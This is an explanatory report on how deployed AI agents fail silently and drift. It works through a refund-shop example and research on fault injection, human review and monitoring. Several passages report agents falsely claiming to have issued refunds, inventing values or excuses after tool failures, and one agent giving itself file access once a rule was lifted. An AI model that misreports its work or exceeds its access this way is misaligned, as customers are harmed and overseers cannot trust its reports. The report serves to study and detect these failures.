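# Silent failure in deployed AI agents: detecting confident errors and gradual drift with scheduled test sets

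## What silent failure and drift mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, files and web services. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings, write code and pay out money. Most software that fails leaves a sign, such as an error message, an alert or a page that will not load. An agent can fail without any such sign, reporting in fluent, confident prose that it finished a job it did wrong or never did. A silent failure is a wrong or missing result delivered as if the task had succeeded, with no error signal that reaches a person.

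Drift is a change over time in how well an agent does its work, whatever the cause. Silent failure makes drift hard to notice. If a team learns of failures only from error messages, its dashboard will look the same whether the agent silently fails at 2% of its jobs or 10%.

### How one run proceeds

When an agent performs an operation, the model at its centre only outputs a structured request. Code outside the model runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, part of its Claude documentation. The code around the model is the harness. It holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool calls, memory, caching and settings. The "agent" a customer uses is always a model and a harness working together.

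An agent differs from older automation because the model chooses the next step. Anthropic reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use, and uses "workflow" for systems whose steps follow code paths a developer wrote in advance.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a week. This is an ordinary job, and OpenAI's *Function calling* guide lists issuing a refund for a lost order as an example of what a tool might do. The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, read the refund policy, tell the payment service to issue a refund, and queue a case for a member of staff. The refund tool deserves the most care because Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transactions as irreversible.

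A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The run goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the customer's request, the system prompt and a description of the four tools.
2. The model produces a tool call: look up order 4471.
3. The harness runs the lookup and passes back the tool result: one kettle, $38.00, delivered six days ago, no refund so far.
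4. The model produces a second tool call, to refund $38.00 on that order. The harness runs it, and the payment service returns a confirmation number.
5. The model calls no more tools and writes the final message, which tells the customer that $38.00 is on its way back to their card.

A harder case might repeat the loop of tool call and result a dozen times. The customer sees only the final message, and nothing in the loop ensures that it matches what happened to the refund. The run ends when the model stops calling tools, even if the task is incomplete, and the model can write "I've refunded $38.00" whether the refund succeeded, failed, or was never attempted.

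### Correct, honest failure, silent failure

Suppose that of the week's 1,000 requests, 900 end correctly (90%), 80 end in honest failure (8%), and 20 end in silent failure (2%). These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

The kettle refund is a correct outcome because the payment records contain the refund that the customer read about. A polite refusal is also correct if the shop accepts returns for 60 days and a customer asks on day 75.

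An honest failure is a run in which the agent says it could not do the task or hands it to a person. In order 5120, the payment service returns an error. The agent tries again, gets the same error, puts the case in the staff queue and tells the customer that a colleague will take over. The customer has to wait and staff have extra work, but the shop knows about the case. The harness also sends every crashed run to this queue, so crashes count among the 80.

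Order 6038 is for a $120 coat. The agent looks up the order, reads the policy, finds that the customer is entitled to a refund, and writes, "I've refunded $120 to your card." But it never called the refund tool, and the payment records show no refund. Every call in the log returned normally, the ticket closes as resolved, and the customer leaves satisfied. This is a silent failure, and it does more harm than the failure on order 5120 because nobody tries to fix it.

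The coat is also an example of false success, a silent failure in which the agent says an action was completed but the system's records show it was not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, defines the term in nearly the same way, as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the system's state, and contrasts it with honest failures, which use wording such as "I'm unable to apply that override". *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) emphasizes evidence instead, defining false success as an unsupported claim that an unavailable action or task succeeded.

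Fabrication is a silent failure in which the agent states a specific result that its tools did not supply. For example, a customer asks when the money will arrive, the status lookup times out, and the agent answers "Thursday". *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gives an example that is harder to spot. A tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent correctly summed those rows to $32,000 but reported it as the total revenue "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

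An agent can invent an excuse as easily as a number, and *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) counts both as fabrication. If the refund agent hits the same timeout and writes that the bank is holding the money for a security check, the message looks like an honest report of a failure, but the agent made up the reason.

Some silent failures fit neither label. For example, the agent might refund a coat bought eight months ago, long past the return window. Its message would match the payment records, but the decision would still be wrong.

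The literature uses "silent failure" in more than one way. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026) applies it to the tool, when a call appears to succeed but part of the information is missing and neither the agent nor the user is notified. In the shop, that would be an order lookup that returns ten of fourteen items without a warning. Such a lookup can cause a silent failure in the sense used here, but an agent that spots the gap and reports it has failed honestly.

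### Components that stop and components that carry on

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers made a similar distinction. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts automatically in response to any internal failure, before the effects become visible. Other machines can detect the halt and take over the work. Order 5120 resembles this kind of failure. A component that keeps running and returns wrong results, as in the coat example, gives other machines no such signal.

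Readers from that field may know "silent failure" in a different sense. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al.) uses it for a system that delivers no service at all, which is almost the opposite of an agent that announces a refund. The paper would class the coat example as an unsignaled failure.

The closest concept in modern systems is gray failure. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and defined the term as a failure in which at least one application using the system detects a problem while the system's own monitor reports it as healthy. In one of their examples, the module that handles requests is stuck, but a separate module keeps sending its regular "heartbeat" signal. The monitor checks only for the heartbeat, so it reports the system as healthy while clients get no service.

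In the shop, the monitor is a dashboard of error counts and response times, and the customer takes the place of the application. A cloud application detects a dead connection quickly, but the buyer of the coat believes the refund went through and may learn that it didn't only from a bank statement. The time between the start of a failure and when a person learns of it is called the time to detection, and a silent failure lengthens it.

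Gray failure also tends to get worse over time. Huang and colleagues describe a system that first suppresses minor faults, then degrades in ways its users notice but its monitor doesn't detect, and finally goes down completely, which the monitor does detect. Their typical case is a memory leak. An agent may never reach that last stage, since it can silently get one refund in ten wrong indefinitely without crashing.

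### Six things that can change

If the refund agent's silent failures rise from 20 a week in March to 50 a week in June, the agent has drifted, even if nobody at the shop touched it. The cause can lie in any of six places:

- The model: the provider retires one version, and its replacement more often announces a refund without calling the refund tool.
- The service that runs the model: the model stays the same, but a fault on some of the provider's servers corrupts its output, and refunds land on the wrong orders.
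- The harness: a developer shortens the system prompt to save money and deletes the line that told the agent to wait for a confirmation number.
- The tools and data: the order lookup starts to return ten items at a time, so the agent refunds ten of the fourteen items in a large order and describes that as the full amount.
- The requests: after the holidays many people return gifts that somebody else paid for, and the agent promises the money to the wrong person.
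- What counts as a correct answer: the shop cuts its return window from 60 days to 30, nobody updates the policy page that the agent reads, and the agent goes on granting refunds that were right last week.

In the last two cases the agent behaves exactly as it did before, but the world has changed. Statisticians call this concept drift. Suppose X stands for a request together with the details of the order, and y for the right decision about it. At time t, a probability distribution p_t(X, y) describes how often each pair occurs. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines concept drift as a change in that distribution between two points in time. Since p(X, y) = p(X) · p(y | X), drift can come from a change in either factor. A change in p(X), the mix of requests, is "virtual" drift, and the gift returns are an example. A change in p(y | X) is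 "real" drift, where the same request now has a different right answer, as with the new return window. Detecting real drift typically takes labelled data, which in the shop means that someone who knows the new policy has to state the right decision.

The word "virtual" is misleading, because the gift returns can still lose the shop money. The definition is also narrower than the one used here. It covers changes in the stream of cases, but not a new model version or a careless edit to the prompt.

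Writers on agents use "drift" in two other senses. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses it for drift within a single run, which begins at the step where the agent's actions stop matching any faithful way of doing the task. For example, a refund agent has drifted in this sense if it starts editing the customer's address. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the word for decline over long interactions. One suggested cause is that old material crowds the text the model works from. Either kind of drift can produce silent failures. In this report, "drift" means a change between this month's runs and those of an earlier month, rather than between the early and late steps of one run.

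### Steps, slopes and luck

Drift can be sudden. When the shop starts using the shortened prompt, silent failures jump from about 20 a week to about 60 and stay there. Drift can also be gradual, with failures rising from 20 a week to 30 and then 40 over several months and no single week standing out.

A steady rise in the weekly count can come from two kinds of change. In what the research literature calls gradual drift, an old and a new condition exist side by side and the new one takes a growing share. If the provider sends a tenth of the shop's traffic to a new model, then a third, then all of it, each run uses either the old model or the new one, but the weekly count climbs smoothly. In incremental drift, the condition changes bit by bit, as when the shop adds a few products with special return terms each month. Drift can also recur, as it will when the gift returns come back next January.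 *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors call an abrupt change a "shift" and keep "drift" for continuous change. Here, "drift" covers both.

Drift is different from ordinary variation. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an agent can answer the same request differently twice. If you send it the coat request five times, it may call the refund tool on four of them and skip it on the fifth, even though nothing has changed in between. Weekly failure counts vary for the same reason. If every request carries a 2% chance of silent failure, 1,000 requests will produce 20 failures on average, but 16 one week and 25 the next would be normal. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count one-off deviations of this kind as drift, and neither does this report. However, *Learning under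 Concept Drift* (2010) points out that the first cases of a gradual drift are easy to mistake for random noise. Telling the two apart takes repeated runs and some statistics.

### The fixed test set

A laboratory checks its balance with a weight of known mass. If the reading shifts and stays shifted, the laboratory suspects the balance rather than the weight. A fixed test set checks an agent in the same way. It is a versioned collection of tasks with known correct outcomes, run repeatedly without change.

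One task in the shop's set might consist of the message about the cracked kettle, a test database that holds order 4471 in its original state, and the correct outcome, which is one refund of $38.00 on that order and no other change to the records. Another would be the request on day 75, for which the correct outcome is no refund. In a third, the payment service is down, and the case should end up in the staff queue. All the tasks run against a copy of the shop's systems, so no money moves. "Versioned" means that any edit to the tasks produces a new version, and the team compares scores only between runs of the same version.

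Where possible, grading uses a state check, in which the grader inspects the records the agent should have changed and ignores what the agent says about them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws the same distinction for a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide calls each attempt at a task a trial and recommends several trials per task because results vary between runs. It also describes sets of tasks that an agent already handles well, which a team runs continuously "to catch any drift". Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* describes running the set on a schedule and again after any change to the agent's configuration.

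The team compares later runs with a baseline from the first rounds, which were repeated while the team judged the agent to be working properly. The shop's live results depend on both how good the agent is and what customers happened to ask that week. The test tasks stay the same, so customer requests don't affect the test results. If the agent gets about 180 of 200 tasks right every week through the spring, and about 165 every week from the middle of June, harder customer requests cannot be the reason. The change points to the system: the model, the service that runs it, the harness, or the tools and data, to the extent that the test copy shares them with the live shop.

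Because its tasks are fixed, the test set cannot detect changes in the requests the agent receives, and its answer key goes out of date when the shop changes its return policy. Other methods monitor the live work. One is what Partnership on AI calls real-time failure detection, in which automated monitors follow an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either stop the run or bring in a person.

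## Why a confident wrong answer costs more than a visible failure

Two of the refund agent's failures left a customer without money. Staff found order 5120 in their queue the same day. Nobody went looking for the missing $120 on order 6038, and most of the difference in cost comes from that delay. A simple formula captures it:

cost of a failure = repair + (harm per week × weeks until found)

Suppose, for illustration, that either kind of failure takes $20 of staff time to repair, and that an undiscovered failure does $15 of harm a week in repeat calls, disputed card payments and lost business. A visible failure reaches a person at once, so it costs only the $20. The shop learns of a silent failure after eight weeks, so it costs $20 + ($15 × 8) = $140, seven times as much. The week's 80 visible failures therefore cost $1,600, and its 20 silent ones cost $2,800.

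Now suppose a developer thinks the agent gives up too easily and adds a line to the system prompt telling it to hand over fewer cases. The staff queue shrinks from 80 cases a week to 40, but the agent is no better at refunds, so the other 40 cases now end in silent failure. Honest failures fall from 8% of cases to 4%, and silent failures rise from 2% to 6%. The success rate is still 90%, but the weekly cost rises from $4,400 to $9,200.

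| Correct / honest / silent | Silent failures found after | Cost of honest failures | Cost of silent failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 80 / 20 | 8 weeks | $1,600 | $2,800 | $4,400 |
| 900 / 80 / 20 | 1 week | $1,600 | $700 | $2,300 |
| 900 / 40 / 60 | 8 weeks | $800 | $8,400 | $9,200 |
| 900 / 40 / 60 | 1 week | $800 | $2,100 | $2,900 |

If the shop keeps the new prompt for eight weeks, until the first complaints come in, it will lose an extra 8 × $4,800 = $38,400. During that time the prompt looks like an improvement on the dashboard, because the share of tickets that close as resolved rises from 92% to 96% and staff have half as many cases to handle.

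The table also shows how much detection time matters. If the shop finds silent failures after one week instead of eight, the original 20 cost $700 instead of $2,800. To save as much by improving the agent, the shop would have to prevent 15 of the 20 failures.

A real shop would struggle to count its silent failures because ordinary monitoring doesn't register them. According to *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, they rarely appear in issue trackers and reliability figures because most companies can't detect them. A shop that estimates its silent failures from its complaints log will probably underestimate them.

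### How an unnoticed error spreads

The formula uses the same amount of harm for every week, but some harm happens all at once. Fortune recalled that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that didn't exist. A customer who buys a ticket because of such a promise has spent the money before anyone can correct the error. Other harm grows because the agent and the systems around it keep using the wrong result.

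An error message gives an agent a reason to stop. In the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. When an agent accepts the wrong value, every later step relies on it.

In a ten-step job, each step might have a 2% chance of a silent error. If the errors are independent, any one of them spoils the job, and no later step corrects it, the job succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. About 18% of runs go wrong, although each step looks 98% reliable. A visible failure at step three can't spread like this, because the run stops and somebody takes over.

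Real errors don't follow the formula exactly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how errors build up, using pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, the model splits an organisation's accounts into files by expense category and then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is damage. The researchers chained ten such pairs (20 edits) on real documents from 52 professional fields and scored how much of each document survived.

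GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after two edits and 71.5% after twenty. The three best models in the test, which newer ones have since overtaken, lost about 25% of the content on average. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same share with every two edits, it would have ended at about 56%, so the damage built up more slowly than the early loss predicted. Even so, an early score was a poor guide to a late one. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits, but 48.3% and 64.1% after twenty. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved without loss.

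The models in that experiment handled each edit in a fresh session and had no memory of earlier mistakes, but the errors stayed in the document from one edit to the next. Errors can persist in a company's records in the same way. Suppose the agent closes the coat buyer's ticket with the note "refund issued". Three weeks later she writes again, and the agent looks up her history, finds the note, and tells her to be patient with her bank. The first silent failure has now caused a second, and there is a written record that appears to support it. If the month's accounts draw on the same tickets, they will be wrong too.

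### Readers who find nothing wrong

The shop could pay someone to inspect every request that looks finished, since nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. In the original week there are 920 of these, 900 correct and 20 silently wrong. Inspecting them at $4 each costs $3,680. Each failure caught would still need a $20 repair, but the shop would avoid the $120 of further harm. Inspection would therefore save at most $2,400, less than it costs. In the worse week, with 60 silent failures, inspecting 960 requests costs $3,840 and could save up to $7,200, which is worthwhile if the inspectors notice the failures.

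In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks in two, and visibly failed the checks in two. In one of the silent defects, code that totalled a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that a passing check did not guarantee correct code.

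Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where they handed over defective code, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Carelessness explains little of this. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test. Much of that checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, could not have found the defect. Participants probed a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and in 35 of those the result was enough to expose the defect. Five times the participant had that evidence on the screen and misread it.

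The experiment can't show how much more often people catch visible failures, because participants had to fix those before they could move on. A visible failure may make people more attentive for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though those 11 cases came from only six people. The 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants caught the refund defect 9 times out of 12, but caught a defect in merging class timetables only once in 12.

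If the shop's inspectors also caught 39%, inspection in the worse week would save about $2,800 and cost $3,840. Refund inspectors have an easier job than the programmers, as long as they open the payment records. The agent's message to the coat buyer is polite and complete, so an inspector who reads only that could miss the error.

People also follow wrong advice when they could have worked out the answer themselves. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved short reasoning puzzles. Some could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or a confident wrong one, at random. In the first experiment, reported in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people without the assistant got about 46% of the puzzles right. People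 with it got 71% right when its answer was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. After opening the chat, they followed wrong advice about 80% of the time and correct advice over 90% of the time. Access to the assistant also raised their confidence, even on the puzzles it got wrong.

The assistant sounded equally sure of its right and wrong answers, and no group saw a hesitant version. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of a confident tone from people's general willingness to accept what an AI system tells them.

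Another set of experiments tested whether people would admit ignorance, as a reviewer must to pass a doubtful case to someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen because the AI would get them wrong, and always let them decline to answer. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, 44% of answers were "I don't know" without AI and 3% with it, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Paying people for correct answers raised the figures with AI only to 8% and 16%. Because of how the questions were chosen, the drop in accuracy is a worst case.

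Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy. In the original week, 900 of the agent's 920 announcements of finished work are true, so an employee who believes any one of them will be right 98% of the time. Trusting each announcement is reasonable, even though it lets the 20 silent failures through.

Giving reviewers more to look at may not help either. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read through an agent's steps. A redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

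### Eight weeks of silent failures in one working system

Laboratory tasks take minutes, so they can't show how long a silent failure lasts in use. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) recorded how long such failures lasted in a personal assistant that had been running on a single Mac since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collected material, had language models summarise it, and sent the results to the owner over WhatsApp and Discord. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour.

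Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 failures during which every automatic indicator stayed green. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair, so the delay before discovery outweighed everything else in the cost formula.

In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a job and wrote "task complete" in a file that it mistook for a scratch file. The surrounding software was set up so that any text in that file made the model reply with only an acknowledgement code, which another component removed from outgoing messages. The owner's messages got no reply for 13 hours, even though every component was working as designed.

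In the 60-day case, a backup was failing because the operating system denied the job access to an external disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as "normal". Six successive explanations proved wrong before the operating system's log showed the cause.

The incident behind the paper's title began with one malformed character in text from the web. It cut short a request to a language model, and the service replied with an error. A logging function wrote the error to the channel that the program used for data, so the cache that should have held summaries of the owner's notes filled with error messages. A second model, which had instructions to find connections across the notes, treated the messages as news. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although there was no crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts many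 open AI models. The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The most important repair was a single operator that sent diagnostic messages to the error channel.

In another incident, an automatic alert ended up in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told them to grant new disk permissions in the system settings. Four of the 22 incidents involved invented content like this. The largest group, eight incidents, had more ordinary causes, such as a finished and tested job that never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule.

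Roughly 70% of the failures came to light because a person read the output and thought it looked odd. This is compatible with the programmers missing 61% of silent defects, because Wu's figure covers only failures that somebody eventually found, some of them after weeks. The owner also read the same digests day after day, and set aside half an hour a week to look at the system's output as a user would.

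### What the existing checks missed

Partway through the eight weeks, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place before each one could have caught it. They could not have fully caught any of the incidents, though they would have given a partial warning of two. Twelve of the 15 had causes that no check had ever covered. The checks Wu added afterwards blocked 13 of the 15 from happening again, at least in part. Wu concludes that an audit works as "a regression engine, not a prediction engine", meaning that it is good at stopping known failures from returning.

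Sixty-seven of the checks had never worked. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but their code was in another. For months it ran empty instructions instead, and every check passed because an empty instruction can't fail.

Wu found them through a practice the paper calls sabotage validation. Whoever adds a check must deliberately create the fault it is supposed to detect, confirm that the check reports it, and then remove the fault. One new check failed this test, and Wu found the other 67 while looking for the reason. The practice also exposed checks that searched the code for a forbidden phrase and matched the phrase in their own text.

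The refund shop could test its alarm in an afternoon. Suppose a nightly check compares the agent's messages with the payment records. In the test copy, a tester adds a message that promises a $120 refund, leaves the refund out of the payment records, and sees whether the alarm goes off. Without that test, a month with no alarms could mean either that the agent's messages matched the records or that the check was broken.

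Wu also tested the whole system with 16 planned faults, of which ten replayed earlier incidents and six targeted suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16, but only after Wu filled gaps that the first round had exposed. Because the operators had chosen these faults and prepared for them, the result doesn't predict how well the checks would catch an unfamiliar one.

The study has serious limits. It covers one system, on one computer, with one unusually attentive owner. The people who ran the system also classified the incidents, and nobody independent repeated the classification. An incident entered the record only if the tests had missed it, so the finding that unit tests caught almost none of them is true partly by definition. The record omits failures that were still undetected in June, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days. The paper is a draft, and Wu discloses that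 Anthropic's Claude helped build the system, write up the incidents and draft the text. Wu has published the incident reports and says that every number traces back to them. The 70% figure and the range of times that failures went undetected describe this assistant and shouldn't serve as estimates for another company's agent. The failure mechanisms are better evidence, because readers can follow each chain of events and look for it in other systems.

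### When the visible failure is the worse one

Some visible failures cost much more than the $20 assumed so far. Suppose a customer writes at 5:30 on a Friday to cancel an order, and the parcel leaves at 6:00. The customer has two open orders, and the agent is 90% sure which one is meant. If it hands the case over, staff won't see it until Monday, when the parcel is gone. Getting the parcel back adds $30 to the usual $20, so the visible failure costs $50. If the agent cancels the likelier order, there is a 10% chance of a silent failure that costs $140, for an expected cost of $14. Acting is cheaper until the chance of a mistake passes 50/140, or about 36%.

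The deciding factor is whether a person can step in before the harm happens. Even on that Friday, the agent could cancel the order and tell staff in a note that it wasn't certain which order the customer meant. Staff would then find a mistake on Monday instead of eight weeks later.

A visible failure can also be hard to diagnose because the error message doesn't give the cause. One of Wu's jobs failed two evenings in a row with "502: Bad Gateway". The original response included the real cause, an exhausted free quota at a model provider, but three pieces of software in turn dropped it, so the owner knew only that something was broken.

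An agent that hands every request to staff never fails silently, but it costs the shop 1,000 × $20 = $20,000 a week, against $4,400 for the agent it replaced. Turning a silent failure into a visible one saves $120, and handing over a request that the agent would have got right wastes $20, so the shop can afford up to six needless handovers for each silent failure it avoids. If the shop already finds silent failures within a week, the saving is only $15, and even one needless handover per failure avoided would lose money, so it can let its agent attempt more of the requests it might get wrong.

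Letting agents decline to answer can greatly reduce wrong answers. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that received faulty data along with a warning about it still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. A short prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer cut this to 18.2%. Whether such a prompt saves money depends on how often the agent also gives up on cases it could have solved. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents raised false alarms in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool call had succeeded. If the refund agent did so at the same rate on its 900 good cases and handed over each case it flagged, staff would get about 240 needless cases a week. These would cost roughly $4,800, more than all the failures in the original week combined.

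Some silent errors do no harm. If the agent refunds the right amount for a cracked kettle but files the reason as "faulty" instead of "damaged in transit", the customer has the money and nobody needs to repair anything. Dissanayake and colleagues accept that light checking can be reasonable when the consequences are limited. The wrong label becomes a problem if a person or another program later relies on it, for example if the purchasing manager counts the returns marked "faulty" to decide which supplier to drop.

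## Testing what an agent does when its tools fail

To find out whether its agent reports broken tools honestly, the shop can use fault injection, in which a tester deliberately breaks a tool in the test copy and sees what the agent reports. This is quicker than waiting for the next outage and reading what the agent told customers, which might take months. Waiting could also miss some failures, because a lookup that returns only part of an order never looks like an outage.

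### Breaking one tool call

For the refund agent, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose a task with a known correct outcome. Here, a customer returns all fourteen items of order 7215, which cost $20 each, and should get $280.
2. Run the task with working tools to confirm that the agent can do it.
3. Choose the call to break, such as the order lookup, and put a few lines of code between the agent and the tool. When the call arrives, the code returns a prepared fault instead of the real result, for example a list that stops after ten items.
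4. Decide what a retry does. A timeout may clear on the second attempt, but a missing permission won't.
5. Let the agent finish, then compare its answer and the payment records with the truth.
6. Sort the run into correct, honest failure or silent failure, and repeat it several times.

Kaynar and colleagues followed the same procedure on a larger scale. Their agents used eight tools on real files, databases and a local web server. Each of the 30 tasks had a second route to the right answer, so it could still be solved after one broken call. The researchers ran each task without faults, then with whichever of the nine fault types applied to it, repeating each condition three times. Across four agents, this came to 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

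A language model graded the runs by comparing each final answer with the correct one. The researchers also tried labelling runs by behaviour, such as "retry loop", but two grading models chose the same label only 67% of the time. When the models only had to decide whether an answer was correct, wrong or an honest failure, they agreed on 94% of runs. These three categories are therefore the better choice for anyone building their own test.

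In this study, "fabricated" means any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact. This is slightly broader than the earlier definition because it includes arithmetic errors made with correct data.

### Nine faults and their results

The table translates each fault into the refund shop and gives the results for all four agents together.

| Fault | Example in the shop | On retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
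|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | The lookup returns ten of fourteen items, with no warning | Still incomplete | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | A price arrives as garbled text | Same garbling | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | The operating system refuses to open the policy file | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | The payment service doesn't answer in time | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
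| Network error | The payment service replies that it is unavailable | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | The payment service rejects the agent's credentials | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script error | The script that adds up the refund stops with an error code | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | The policy file isn't where the agent looks for it | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
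| Database locked | The order database is busy and refuses the query | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial success led to the most fabrication in every agent. On order 7215, the refund agent would pay $200 instead of $280, even though every price it added up would be real. The 38.3% figure is probably too low, because in 84 runs the fault was triggered but didn't change the result, for instance when the result had only one row.

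When permission is denied, the agent has nothing to add up, and 78.1% of those runs ended in honest failure. The rate was that high partly because the test rules barred agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted this rule, one agent, DeepSeek-V4, went from 9.7% correct to 81.9%. A shop would probably keep the rule and accept the honest failures rather than let an agent grant itself access.

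Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the choice of model, but the difference is modest. Fault type explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. Most of the variation came from other things, such as the task and chance.

### How far to trust an answer

The agents differed widely in how often they were right. Success rates ran from 18.9% to 67.6%, and fabrication from 5.5% to 25.9%. A person who receives an answer needs another number, the share of answers that are wrong:

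wrong share = fabricated ÷ (correct + fabricated)

The calculation excludes honest failures because they give the reader no result to believe. The rate is 5.5 ÷ 73.1, or about 7.5%, for DeepSeek-V4 and 19.0 ÷ 81.9, or about 23%, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
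| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 7.5% |

Haiku and DeepSeek have similar success rates, at 63% and 68%, so a team that compared only those rates would miss the difference in what their failures cost. An honest failure costs the shop $20 and a silent one $140, so 100 faulted runs would cost about $3,000 with Haiku and $1,300 with DeepSeek.

These rates apply only to runs in which the tester planned a fault. If 3% of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests hit a tool fault, or 30 runs, a 19% fabrication rate would produce about six silent failures a week, and a 5.5% rate would produce one or two. The shop has to work out its own fault rate, and its error log will miss the truncated lookups.

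### Silent ingestion

Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%, while agents that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7%. These rates don't fit the explanation that an agent retries a failing call until it runs out of steps, then makes something up. Kaynar and colleagues propose a mechanism they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying or commenting, and builds its answer on it.

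Truncated results never visibly fail, so runs with them are automatically counted as low-retry and raise that group's fabrication rate. The group's higher rate therefore doesn't show that more retries would make an agent honest. For access denials, where agents could see the failure, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often they retried. For partial and malformed data, the researchers instead counted how often agents repeated the affected call. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more often helps.

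A better test made the same tool call fail in the same tasks and varied only what the call returned. Agents fabricated information in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty one, and 16.0% after an explicit denial. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with a partial result to zero with a denial, while the smallest Llama model's fell only from 37% to 33%.

Written reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to notice the gap. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning step before it acts, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial data. Adding an instruction never to invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, mostly by reducing fabrication on faults that gave an explicit error. The rate on partial data was 40%, no better than before, because an agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to think it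 is inventing anything.

Truncation is much less harmful when the agent can see it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the tool's output visibly stopped before the value the user had asked for, and only 3.5% of answers were dishonest. Truncated results therefore make a better test when they look complete.

### Checking the final answer with code

Many fabrications leave a mismatch that ordinary code can find. If the status lookup timed out and the agent promises the money for "Thursday", no tool output contains "Thursday". Kaynar and colleagues built a Monitor that applies checks of this kind before an answer goes out:

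- If the answer contains no value that code can check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
- If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the tools returned and objects to a mismatch.
- If none of the main values in the answer appears in any tool output, code objects.
- If the answer passes, a language model checks whether it addresses the question the user asked.

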